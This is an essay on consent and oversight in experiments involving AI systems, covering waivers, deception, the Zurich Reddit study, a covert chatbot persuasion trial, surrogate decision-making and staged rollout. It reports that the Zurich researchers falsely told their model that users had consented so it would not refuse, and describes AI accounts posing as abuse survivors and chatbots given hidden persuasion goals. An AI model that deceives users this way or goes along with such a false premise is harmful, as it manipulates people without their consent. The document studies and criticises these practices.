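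The simplest remedy is for the developer to store conversations for a fixed period before training on them, so that anyone who withdraws during that period can have theirs left out entirely. The consent form should give the date after which this is no longer possible.

### Why accepting the terms of service isn't enough

Companies that experiment on users can cite acceptance of the terms of service as consent, as Facebook's researchers did with its data use policy in the emotional contagion study. The Common Rule requires that people have a real opportunity to consider and discuss the research, but most users accept terms within seconds to reach the product. The terms may mention "research" or "improving our services," but they can't describe the purpose and risks of an experiment designed after the user signed up. Under the rule, people who decline to join a study must not lose anything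 they are otherwise entitled to, whereas users who decline the terms can't use the service. The rule also forbids consent forms from releasing researchers from liability for negligence, and companies commonly try to limit their liability in their terms of service.

A company could reply that users expect software to change and would soon stop reading consent forms if they got one for every small test. The people who agreed might also differ from those who didn't, which would make the results less useful. And, as Meyer has argued about A/B tests, nobody demands consent when a company imposes an untested change on everyone.

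This reply has considerable merit, but it is an argument for waiving consent and doesn't show that users gave it. A company that considers an experiment too harmless to require consent can say so and let a review body examine the claim. If the company insists that users have already agreed, it avoids that examination.

### When a board may waive consent

The Common Rule lets an IRB waive consent if it finds, and documents, that all of these conditions hold:

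1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research with information that doesn't identify people.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, participants will receive further relevant information afterward.

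Whether consent may be waived depends largely on the word "practicably." Prisma Health's *Consent Waiver Guidance* gives its usual meanings as feasible or capable of being done. On that reading, a researcher can't get a waiver just because asking would be expensive or because many people would say no, since consent exists partly to let people refuse.

A board may also alter consent rather than waive it, for example by letting researchers withhold the study's true purpose. To do so, it must make the same five findings, and it can't drop general requirements such as using understandable language.

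The test for a waiver is looser when state or local officials conduct or approve research on public benefit programs. The board needs to find only that the research concerns such a program and could not practicably proceed without the waiver. A city testing an AI system that decides who gets housing aid could receive a waiver even if the risk were more than minimal, though the board would still have to judge the risk reasonable. The FDA's consent rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (1981), has its own exceptions.

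### Extra duties when researchers deceive people

Researchers can ask people to agree to be deceived without revealing the deception. HHS's *Attachment B* (2017), which contains SACHRP's advice on benign behavioral interventions, describes a study of restaurant customers who agree to complete a survey after their meal. The researchers tell every customer that they will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end, then randomly choose which customers see a suggested service charge. SACHRP thought this study could be exempt from review.

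SACHRP took a different view of a simulated dating app in which a member of the research team rejects every student. The students also know in advance that the researchers are hiding something, but SACHRP expected many of them to feel humiliated, both when they were rejected and when they learned the truth. A companion chatbot that turned cold to see how its users reacted would raise the same problem.

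Universities add their own conditions. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) allows an exemption for deception only if the hidden information is unlikely to affect people's willingness to take part and researchers don't mislead them about anything upsetting. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* requires the lead researcher to show that alternatives are inadequate, debrief participants, and respond to any who become distressed.

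Debriefing means telling participants afterward what the researchers hid and why. In an AI study, it should identify the false statements, since people may still believe them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which a language model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The model could substantially increase belief as well as reduce it, but later corrections reversed the increase. This is encouraging evidence for specific corrections, but it doesn't show that a vague notice about "possible inaccuracies" would work. Corrections also can't undo a participant's experience of confiding in someone who didn't exist.

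### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview is a good test of these rules because the researchers asked nobody in the forum for consent. The forum has almost 4 million users. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and a poster who has a change of mind awards a "delta" to the comment responsible. From November 2024 to March 2025, accounts run largely by AI joined these discussions. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous summary by the researchers, explains that they randomly assigned each post to one of three groups:

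- **Generic:** the language models received only the post.
- **Personalization:** another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
- **Community aligned:** a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's own style.

For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, and the account usually posted it about 15 minutes after the original post appeared.

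Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. In all, the accounts posted 1,783 comments, The Decoder reported.

The researchers reported that 18% of personalized AI comments earned a delta, as did 17% of generic and 9% of community-aligned ones, compared with 3% of human comments. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the design, therefore had no clear advantage over writing generic comments. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, so the gap between AI and human comments may partly reflect which posts the system chose to answer. They also discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061, so more than half of the posts exposed someone to the experiment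 without contributing to the main result.

#### What the ethics committee did

A University of Zurich researcher submitted the plan for the Reddit study to a faculty ethics committee in April 2024, as one of four studies. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee called it "exceptionally challenging." The committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with Reddit's rules, but they did neither. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the committee's decisions were "not legally binding."

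The researchers nonetheless wrote that the committee had approved their study. A committee in this position can make a project look more credible without being able to stop it, so anyone who sees a claim of approval should ask to see the decision and any conditions attached to it.

The university also said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its staff or students were engaged in it while it ran. But it had given the principal investigator a formal warning. Its position resembles Cornell's in the Facebook case.

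#### What the researchers told the model

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers falsely told the model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data," so it should not worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably thought the model might otherwise refuse. The researchers said they had used only broad demographic traits, but The Decoder noted that their registered plan included instructions to use personal information to make arguments more persuasive.

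Review boards routinely read everything that participants will see. For an AI experiment, they should also read what the researchers tell the model, which in this case would have revealed both the profiling and the lie about consent.

#### The researchers' defense and the critics

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in late April 2025, after the researchers contacted them. The researchers argued that people on this forum ask for their views to be challenged, that the study would not have been feasible with disclosure, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They thought the findings could help platforms defend against real manipulation.

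Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert of Cornell worried about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal research ethics commission, objected that the researchers had deliberately broken a community's rules, and he doubted the quality of the science. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on the forum's members. That method is much safer, but it can't show how a live conversation would have gone.

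#### Would it have qualified for a waiver?

The Common Rule didn't govern this experiment, but its criteria help separate the objections.

The university judged the risks minimal. That judgment has some basis, because minimal risk is measured against the risks of daily life, and people often encounter liars online. But a survivor of sexual assault might have confided her own story to an AI posing as another survivor. A researcher who read only the AI's comments before they were posted would not have prevented that.

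Whether the study was practicable with consent depends on what the researchers wanted to learn. They had to conceal the AI accounts to test whether these could pass unnoticed in a real forum, but they could have recruited volunteers to test whether AI arguments change minds. The later findings that Hedrih and Tomaino describe suggest that disclosure does not necessarily make AI less persuasive, although neither finding came from a public forum and the Zurich team could not have known about them in 2024.

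The condition on identifiable information is hard to apply here because the posts were public. A board might still treat an inferred ethnicity or political orientation as private information that the experiment had created. If so, it could have asked the researchers to drop the personalization group, since the other two groups didn't need profiles.

The clearest problem is the effect on people's rights. The forum banned AI comments, so its members had some reason to believe they were talking to people, and the experimenters deliberately took that protection away. A board could accept that the risk was minimal and still refuse a waiver for this reason. Permission from the moderators would have removed the rule violation but would not have counted as consent from the members.

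The moderators' later announcement could reach only people who still read the forum or saw the news. In a proper debriefing, each poster would have learned which comments came from the experiment, which personal details were invented, and whether a model had profiled them.

#### What followed

The university declined to block publication, saying the project had produced important insights and that suppressing them would be disproportionate. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The ethics committee said it would adopt stricter reviews and coordinate with online communities before such studies. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo reported on the case. The university told Research Live that it would investigate (*Researchers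 used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*), but it doesn't seem to have announced an outcome.

The experiment entered the research literature even though the paper was withheld. Retraction Watch had saved a copy of the summary, and in 2026 Jaidka and Ahmed published their own analysis of the AI comments. The people whose posts drew those comments have now been part of at least two studies, and they were not asked about the first.

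### A covert experiment with consenting adults

Velez and colleagues showed that researchers can study hidden persuasion with people who know they are in a study. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three US states, and 4,423 enrolled on a chatbot platform. After these people had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For one group of 1,422 people, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without that instruction for eight weeks, and 632 of these people then had one openly persuasive conversation.

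The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader index showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved opinion by 21 points. Only 44% of the covert group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the platform seemed biased and was trying to persuade them.

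Participants gave informed consent before enrolling. The researchers told them how long the study would last, how much they would earn, how to set up the platform, and that they might encounter persuasive information. This was much more than anyone on r/changemyview was told, but the researchers did not say that the chatbot might have a hidden goal. A cautiously worded consent form could have disclosed that without naming the topic.

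The IRBs at Yale and Columbia both judged the study exempt, but the paper doesn't name the category of exemption. If they relied on the exemption for benign interventions, they must have interpreted its requirement that the intervention be "brief" generously. SACHRP, whose advice isn't binding, advised that the intervention should take no more than a few hours, all on a single day, and it rejected the exemption for a study that played music to nursing home residents every night for two weeks. The boards may have relied on another category, or thought that a sentence or two of argument in an occasional conversation was brief enough.

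It is also unclear what participants learned afterward, because the study's ethics statement mentions no debriefing. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the main one, which could have justified delaying a debriefing, but they canceled the survey because the effect was so small.

Debriefing seems more important for an earlier test on the same platform. For about a week in July 2026, the chatbot had instructions to argue to one of two randomly assigned groups that social media benefits mental health, and not to volunteer any harms. It gave the other group a balanced account. If someone in the one-sided group showed distress, the chatbot was supposed to drop the argument. Eight weeks after the test ended, people in that group were still somewhat less likely than the others to think scientists consider social media harmful, though the difference had faded by the following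 survey. A parent deciding during those weeks whether to give a child a phone would have wanted to know where that impression came from.

Asking for consent had drawbacks. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, and those who took part were more politically engaged than voters in general. Velez and colleagues also acknowledge that participants knew they might encounter persuasion, which may have made them more resistant. The Zurich team's wish for a more natural setting was therefore reasonable, but that doesn't mean the extra realism justified what they did to get it.

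### A consent design for the companion chatbot's adult users

The invented company wants 960,000 adults in each group. It would struggle to justify a waiver, because it doesn't know whether the new version will cause more mental health emergencies and it can easily ask every user for consent through the app. The 80,000 teenagers need a separate decision.

The company should ask adults first and randomize only those who agree. If it asked only the people receiving the new version, they might differ from everyone else in ways that affected the results. The opening screen could read:

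> We are doing research to find out whether a new version of this chatbot is better or worse for people than the one you have now. If you join, a computer will choose one of the two versions for you at random. You will use it for eight weeks, and we won't tell you which it is until the study ends. Both versions are AI, and no person writes the replies. The new version learned from users' ratings, so it may tell you what you want to hear. We don't know whether it makes a mental health crisis more or less likely. We will store your conversations. Staff may read them if our software detects a danger, but you can't rely on this in an emergency. You can say no and keep the version you have. If you join, you can leave at any time and go back to it, with your past conversations intact.

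Further screens would cover the remaining items, including compensation for injury, a contact outside the product team, and emergency numbers. The request should come from the company in ordinary text, because someone who regards the chatbot as a friend may find it hard to refuse a request from it. The app should not show the request during a distressing conversation, and should give people at least a day to decide. Two short questions could check whether they understand that they may get the new version and that they can leave the study.

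Participants should choose separately whether to allow training on their conversations, with neither answer selected in advance. People who refuse can still join the study. The company would wait until 30 days after the study ends before training on the conversations, so that participants could read the results first. The consent form should say that withdrawing after that date would affect only models trained later.

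The company should not change either version during the eight weeks, except to make urgent safety fixes, which it should report to the review body immediately. If it retrains either version, it should ask participants for consent again.

If participants withdraw because the new version of the chatbot is harming them, and the company erases all their data, that version will look safer than it is. The consent form should therefore ask participants to let the company keep only a minimal record after they withdraw, showing which version they had, when they left and any emergency they had already reported. They could also agree to a short survey after leaving, and to let the company learn of emergencies that happen outside the app.

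Fewer people will take part. If adults make up 96% of all users, as in the two groups, the company has 9.6 million adults to ask, and 20% would have to agree to fill the experiment. If only 5% agreed, each group would have 240,000 people and about 48 expected emergencies. By the same formula as before, the company would have a 59% chance of detecting a 50% rise in emergencies, down from 99%, and a 7% chance of detecting a 10% rise. It could run the study for longer if the participants agreed, but it shouldn't enroll people who had said no to make the groups larger.

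When the study ends, the company should tell each participant which version they used and what the comparison found, including any increase in emergencies. Participants who used the new version should be able to go back to the old one while they decide what to do about their conversations.

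## Deciding who may consent for others

The company in the invented case can ask its adult users for consent, but under American research rules the 80,000 teenagers in its two groups can't consent for themselves. Other experiments involve people who are unconscious or have advanced dementia, and some affect whole towns. In these cases someone else has to decide, and a review body has to check that this person has the authority to do so and a reasonable chance of deciding well.

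### Children

Under the federal rules on research with children, parents give "permission" and a child who is capable of it gives "assent," which means actively agreeing, not merely failing to object. The board decides which children can assent, based on their age, maturity and state of mind. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* says that doctors treating older adolescents who are capable of deciding should follow their wishes, as they would with adults. The research rules don't go that far, since a 17-year-old can usually refuse to join a study but usually can't join without a parent's permission.

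The requirements depend on the risk and on what the child stands to gain:

| Type of study | Permission needed |
|---|---|
| Minimal risk | One parent |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | One parent, if the board considers that sufficient |
| Slightly more than minimal risk and no direct benefit, but likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | Both parents, with some exceptions |
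| Other research on a serious problem affecting children | Both parents, with some exceptions, plus federal approval after expert advice and public comment |

A board applying these standards would have trouble fitting the companion chatbot study into any of the first three rows. The company doesn't know whether the new version will cause more mental health emergencies, so it can't easily call the risk minimal. Teenagers may enjoy the new version more, but enjoyment is a weak basis for claiming direct benefit, and they don't share a disorder that the study would investigate. The board should probably exclude them until it has seen the adults' results. Excluding them permanently would be a mistake if the company released the new version to teenagers anyway.

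For a later study of teenagers, the platform could obtain both kinds of agreement in this order:

1. Ask the teenager privately whether the company may contact a parent, because the request itself reveals that the teenager uses a companion chatbot.
2. Check that the person who replies is an adult and, as far as possible, the teenager's parent or guardian.
3. Give the parent the full study information, and explain that joining won't let them read the conversations.
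4. If the parent agrees, ask the teenager again on a separate screen, and let either of them end participation later.

The second step is the weakest. US law requires online services to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, and companies check with payment cards, identity documents or video calls. These methods can show that someone is an adult, but a teenager could ask an older friend to pose as a parent. Recruiting through schools or clinics would be slower but more reliable. A board can waive parental permission when it wouldn't protect the child, such as when the parents are abusive, if another safeguard replaces it.

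If 10% of the families agreed, each group would have 4,000 teenagers, and researchers would expect fewer than one emergency in each. A study that size could measure lost sleep, distress or dependence on the chatbot, but it couldn't show whether emergencies had become more common.

### Adults who can't decide for themselves

When an adult can't consent, researchers ask a legally authorized representative. State law usually determines who this is. In medical care, it is typically someone the patient chose earlier or, if they chose no one, the next of kin.

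Representatives are supposed to try to make the choice the person would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. If they can't tell what that would be, they should choose what is best for the person's overall well-being, which is called the best-interests standard. Suppose a care home wants to test an AI companion on a woman with advanced dementia. If she spent her life refusing to talk to answering machines, substituted judgment suggests saying no, even if her daughter thinks the companion would do her good.

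Representatives are often wrong about what someone would choose. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a long coma, and their representatives tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives, the predictions were right about 68% of the time. Representatives whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make predictions more accurate. Doctors did worse than representatives in several studies.

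Predictions about joining research can be worse still. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs on scenarios involving a stroke. Representatives were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment. But nearly everyone wanted the drug, so even a representative who knew nothing about the patient would usually have been right. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

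κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of representatives chose the drug, so chance alone would produce 95.1% agreement. Kappa was therefore (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In another scenario, the choice was whether to join an adaptive trial, which uses early results to change how later patients are treated. Patients and representatives agreed only about half the time, and kappa was −0.02.

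Pfeilsticker, Siqueri and colleagues (2020), in *Intensive care unit patients' opinion on enrollment in clinical research*, surveyed 208 patients in São Paulo who were well enough to answer, along with their representatives. About 74% of the patients were willing to join a study, while 87% of the representatives would have enrolled them, and agreement between the two was slight (kappa 0.11). Relying on these representatives would have enrolled more patients than were willing, although the survey asked them what they would authorize, not what they thought the patient would say.

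Patients may accept this system despite its errors. In *Learning from stakeholders to inform good practice guidance on consent to research*, 68% of the patients surveyed thought it acceptable for relatives to consent to research for someone too ill to decide. Some people may care more about who decides than about whether that person correctly guesses what the patient would want.

Johansson and Broström (2016) argue in *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research* that representatives should generally refuse when they are unsure and the study offers the person no benefit. Enrolling someone who would have refused goes against their wishes, as does excluding someone who would have agreed, but only enrollment exposes the person to the study's risks and burdens or might use them merely as a means to help others. Enrollment may also violate a human right, since the *International Covenant on Civil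 and Political Rights* bars scientific experimentation on people without their free consent, and nobody has a matching right to join a study that can't help them.

This is a sensible default for an individual representative. But if every representative followed it, developers would learn little about how their products affect people with dementia, who might then use products that hadn't been tested with people like them. Asking people in the early stages of dementia whether they would join such studies later would reduce the uncertainty about what some of them would want.

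### Letting an AI predict the patient's choice

If relatives guess so poorly, software might do better. Shalowitz and colleagues used surveys of the American public to create a simple rule, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and representatives were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are higher than the overall 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

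*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used more detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%.

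*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed further training a language model on material by or about the individual patient, such as emails, interviews and health records. Doctors could then describe the medical situation and ask the model what the patient would probably choose. In an encouraging but preliminary early result, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and a prototype. Checking the predictions required participants who could answer for themselves.

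Critics object that such a model might present someone else's views as the patient's. *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) warns that it could default to the most common opinion in its general training data, even if the patient thought the opposite. The paper also doubts that the model could understand the patient's reasons, though Starke and Jox later helped build the Swiss predictor. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies that a prediction can be useful without such understanding, and that a model could point relatives to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. It argues that only testing can settle how accurate the model will be.

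That email illustrates another objection, which the title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sums up. If the patient left clear evidence of a preference, a person could read it, and if the patient left none, the model has no personal information to use. I think this objection underrates the cases in between, where the evidence is hundreds of small remarks that no relative would have time to find.

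Even a model that was accurate on average would have other limits. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on those records could treat distrust of doctors as a wish to be resuscitated. Changing preferences are another limit, for relatives as well as software. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

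These tests concerned medical treatment, so predictions about joining an experiment need their own evidence. Overall accuracy can be misleading. A program that predicted "yes" for every patient in the São Paulo survey would have been right 74% of the time, but it would have enrolled all 55 patients who didn't want to take part. A board should ask how often the predictor correctly identifies people who would refuse, and test it on answers its developers haven't seen.

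Even a good predictor should only advise the representative. Of 26 experienced representatives interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of using one, but a major theme was that representatives should keep control of the decision. Some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. An organization that wants to enroll patients has a similar conflict of interest, so it shouldn't run the software that predicts whether they would agree.

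### Emergencies in which there is no time to ask

Sometimes a patient is unconscious and researchers can't reach a relative before treatment has to begin. In the FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), the agency created what it called a "narrow exception" for such research. The conditions in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* include the following:

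- Patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- Patients can't consent, treatment must begin before a representative could feasibly do so, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance.
- The study could directly benefit the patients, and animal and other preclinical studies support that hope.
- Researchers could not practicably do the study without the exception.

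A doctor who isn't involved in the study must agree with the board's findings. Researchers must also try to reach a representative while treatment could still work or, failing that, give another family member a chance to object. They must tell the patient or family about the study as soon as feasible. An independent data monitoring committee oversees the trial.

Before the trial, researchers must consult representatives of the communities their patients will come from and publicly disclose the plan, including its risks and expected benefits. Afterward, they must publish the results. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in a trial of two common sedatives for patients who urgently needed a breathing tube. Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms, and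 92% either agreed with enrolling people without consent or were indifferent. The researchers also held town halls and small discussion groups, and ran advertisements that were viewed more than 1.2 million times. Anyone who didn't want to take part could get an "opt-out" bracelet.

At each site, the consultation took about 139 hours of staff time and cost $18,822, which is modest for a trial with 2,365 patients. But an opt-out bracelet protects only people who have heard of the trial. According to *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial*, nobody has clearly established whether traditional consultation reaches the right people or produces useful feedback.

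An AI system that recommends treatment during a cardiac arrest might qualify for this exception. A companion chatbot could not, because its users are conscious and the company can ask for their consent on the device they are using.

When a board waives consent for a study outside emergencies, consulting community members can still improve the study. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (Largent, Joffe and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of longer dialysis sessions that ended early, largely because patients didn't want to stay longer than others at the same clinic. The trial's researchers thought consulting more patients beforehand might have led to a better design. Largent and colleagues see consultation as a way to show respect and discover burdens that researchers and boards have missed. But the people consulted are rarely the ones enrolled, so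 their approval isn't consent from the participants.

### Gatekeepers: moderators, employers and cities

*Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) sets out rules for trials that assign whole schools, hospital wards or towns to one treatment or another. Gatekeepers, such as head teachers, should not consent on behalf of a group's members. If the trial could substantially affect the group's interests and the gatekeeper has legitimate authority to decide for the group, researchers should get the gatekeeper's permission. They still need the participants' consent unless a board waives it, and assigning people in groups does not excuse researchers from asking them. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) described an update to the statement as forthcoming.

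Forum moderators can reasonably consent on behalf of members. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst compares them to a school administration and argues that the Zurich researchers needed their authorization. Moderators know the forum's rules and can say whether an experiment would damage trust among its members. But members don't usually elect them, and researchers can't learn from a moderator's permission whether a particular member would mind being deceived.

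Employers have clearer authority over their workplaces but a stronger conflict of interest. An employer can let outside researchers approach its staff. But when it tests an AI assistant on its own employees, as Alibaba did, it is the experimenter and can't also serve as an independent gatekeeper. Weijer and colleagues want boards to pay special attention to people whose position in a hierarchy makes it harder for them to refuse. Employees should be able to decline without their manager finding out, and the company shouldn't use the results to judge individual performance.

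An elected city government has a better claim to speak for a group, but experienced researchers interviewed for *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* had trouble identifying who had legitimate authority over a municipality and how far that authority went. A city that manages its own traffic signals can permit a company to test AI control of them. That permission wouldn't allow the company to track residents' phones, because the city has no authority to waive their privacy.

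### What a road user has agreed to

A pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless car has accepted some of the ordinary risks of traffic, but hasn't necessarily agreed to help a company test its software. Most people can't avoid public roads, and many can't tell which cars are driving themselves, so their presence on the road is poor evidence of consent.

Under the Ottawa Statement, the pedestrian probably isn't a research participant either. A person is a participant only if they are the intended recipient of an intervention, they are the direct target of a change to their environment, researchers interact with them to collect data about them, or researchers collect identifiable private information about them. A passerby whom the car merely detects doesn't clearly meet any of these criteria. If a company recruited nearby residents to walk in front of its cars, those residents would more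 likely be participants.

Driverless car companies can't ask every road user for consent, so a public authority has to give permission. That authority should require evidence that the cars are no more dangerous than the human drivers they replace, including to cyclists and people in wheelchairs, because an overall crash rate could hide a higher risk to these groups. It also needs the power to withdraw permission, as California did with Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Insurance should cover injured bystanders without requiring them to identify the software error that caused the crash.

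### Surveying a sample instead of asking everyone

A company might survey a sample of users and treat their answers as permission to enroll the rest. Researchers have used surveys to support a waiver of consent. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial* describes a test of a phone app meant to get more bystanders to help people in cardiac arrest. An IRB required consultation first. Only 187 people answered an online survey, and fewer than 4% of them expressed concern about the waiver.

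Suppose the developer of the companion chatbot asks 400 randomly chosen users whether they would object to being placed in the test without being asked, and 12% say yes. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percentage points. If the company then gave the new version to 1 million people without asking them, it would enroll about 120,000 objectors. Allowing for the margin of error, the number could be anywhere from about 88,000 to 152,000. Surveying 40,000 people would shrink the margin to about 0.3 points, but it would leave just as many objectors in the experiment.

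The survey is useful evidence about whether most users find the plan acceptable, and it can also show why others object. If many object to staff reading their conversations, the company can change that part of the design and ask again. But 400 users would include only about 16 teenagers. If half of those 16 objected, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points, so the board would know very little about what teenagers in general think of the plan.

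The other 88% can't consent for the 12%. If the waiting-room survey was representative, about 190 of the 2,365 patients in the sedative trial might have objected. The researchers had no way to ask those patients in time, and both sedatives were already in common use. The chatbot company has no such excuse, because its own survey shows that it can reach its users.

Telling everyone about the test and letting them opt out would be better than relying on the survey, but it would still miss some objectors. If half the objectors never noticed the message, 60,000 of them would remain in the experiment. The company should ask each person to opt in.

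### Consent for whole populations

The same problem arises on a much larger scale when a developer releases a powerful AI system to the public, which some critics call an experiment on everyone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has made related arguments and signed the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments." According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, the letter warned that AI labs were racing to deploy systems that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control," and called for a six-month pause to develop safety protocols. Bengio told Research Money, in *AI development is like speeding in a car*, that people need a healthy debate to make "the right collective decisions."

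Releasing a model is like running an experiment in some respects. Developers learn about the model's faults from its release, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update it later withdrew. A model can also hurt people who never use it, for example if a criminal uses it to defraud them, and those people have no way to withdraw.

Developers can reply that releasing a product isn't research, because its main purpose is to provide a service and makers learn something from every new product. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* argues that if a government is going to introduce a public program everywhere anyway, researchers who study the rollout may not be in a position to justify the program itself, because they didn't choose it. An AI developer can't use that defense, since it both decides on the release and studies the results.

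If a release could seriously harm people who haven't agreed to it, they have a reason to demand some control over it, whether or not the developer collects data. The argument over the word "experiment" therefore matters less than it seems. Requiring consent from each of them would let a single person block any release. Societies don't give individuals such a veto over power stations or new roads. They usually rely on public institutions to decide which risks a company may impose.

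A legislature has the strongest claim to consent for others. Voters can remove its members, and it can set safety standards, require compensation and order a product off the market. Legislators can authorize a risk and take responsibility for it, but their permission isn't consent in the sense used in research ethics. If a release really were a scientific experiment on everyone, a majority vote couldn't satisfy the human rights covenant's requirement that each person freely consent.

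A citizens' assembly could advise on who may consent for others. Its organizers select ordinary people at random, usually balancing the group by age, sex and region, and the members hear evidence and debate before making recommendations. Ireland used such an assembly before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Members have time to learn about a subject that most voters and many legislators haven't studied, but they are unelected and voters can't remove them. With 100 members chosen purely at random, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have a 37% chance of getting no seat, so organizers would need to seek out people who are especially exposed to the risk.

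An assembly therefore resembles the community consultation before an emergency trial. It can improve a decision and make it more legitimate, but the legislature remains responsible for the decision. Neither the assembly nor the legislature can speak for people in other countries, who may be able to use the same model the day it is released and will face some of its risks even if they never use it.

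## Widening exposure in stages and setting stopping rules

A board that approves an experiment can limit how many people it might hurt by requiring the experimenter to start with a few people under close watch and add more only when the results justify it. If the researchers who gave the drug TGN1412 to six men at about the same time had waited a day after the first dose, they would have injured one man instead of six. In an AI experiment, each expansion adds risk in two ways, because more people are exposed and professionals usually check less of the system's work.

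### From silent trial to sampling

| Stage | What happens | What the developer should show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The system runs on live cases, but nobody sees or acts on its output | It is accurate for each important group and recognizes cases it shouldn't handle |
| Full human checking | A professional approves each output before it reaches anyone | Reviewers find no serious errors, and they notice errors planted to test them |
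| Checking afterward | Output takes effect at once and a professional reviews all of it later | Serious errors are very rare, and reviewers find mistakes in time to undo them |
| Sampling | A professional reviews only a fraction of the output | No later stage, but the developer has to keep showing that the sample would reveal a problem |

Suppose a hospital wants software to flag strokes on brain scans. In a silent trial, it runs the software on live scans but hides the results from the treating doctors. Researchers later compare these results with the final diagnoses. They learn whether the software works with this hospital's scanners and patients, and how often it crashes. The trial doesn't show how doctors will react to the software's warnings, which they might trust too much or ignore after a few false alarms.

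The board also has to decide in advance what happens if the software finds a stroke that the doctors missed. If nobody opens the results until the patient has gone home, nobody knowingly withholds a warning. If researchers see results sooner, they should pass on urgent findings, even though this spoils the comparison for those patients.

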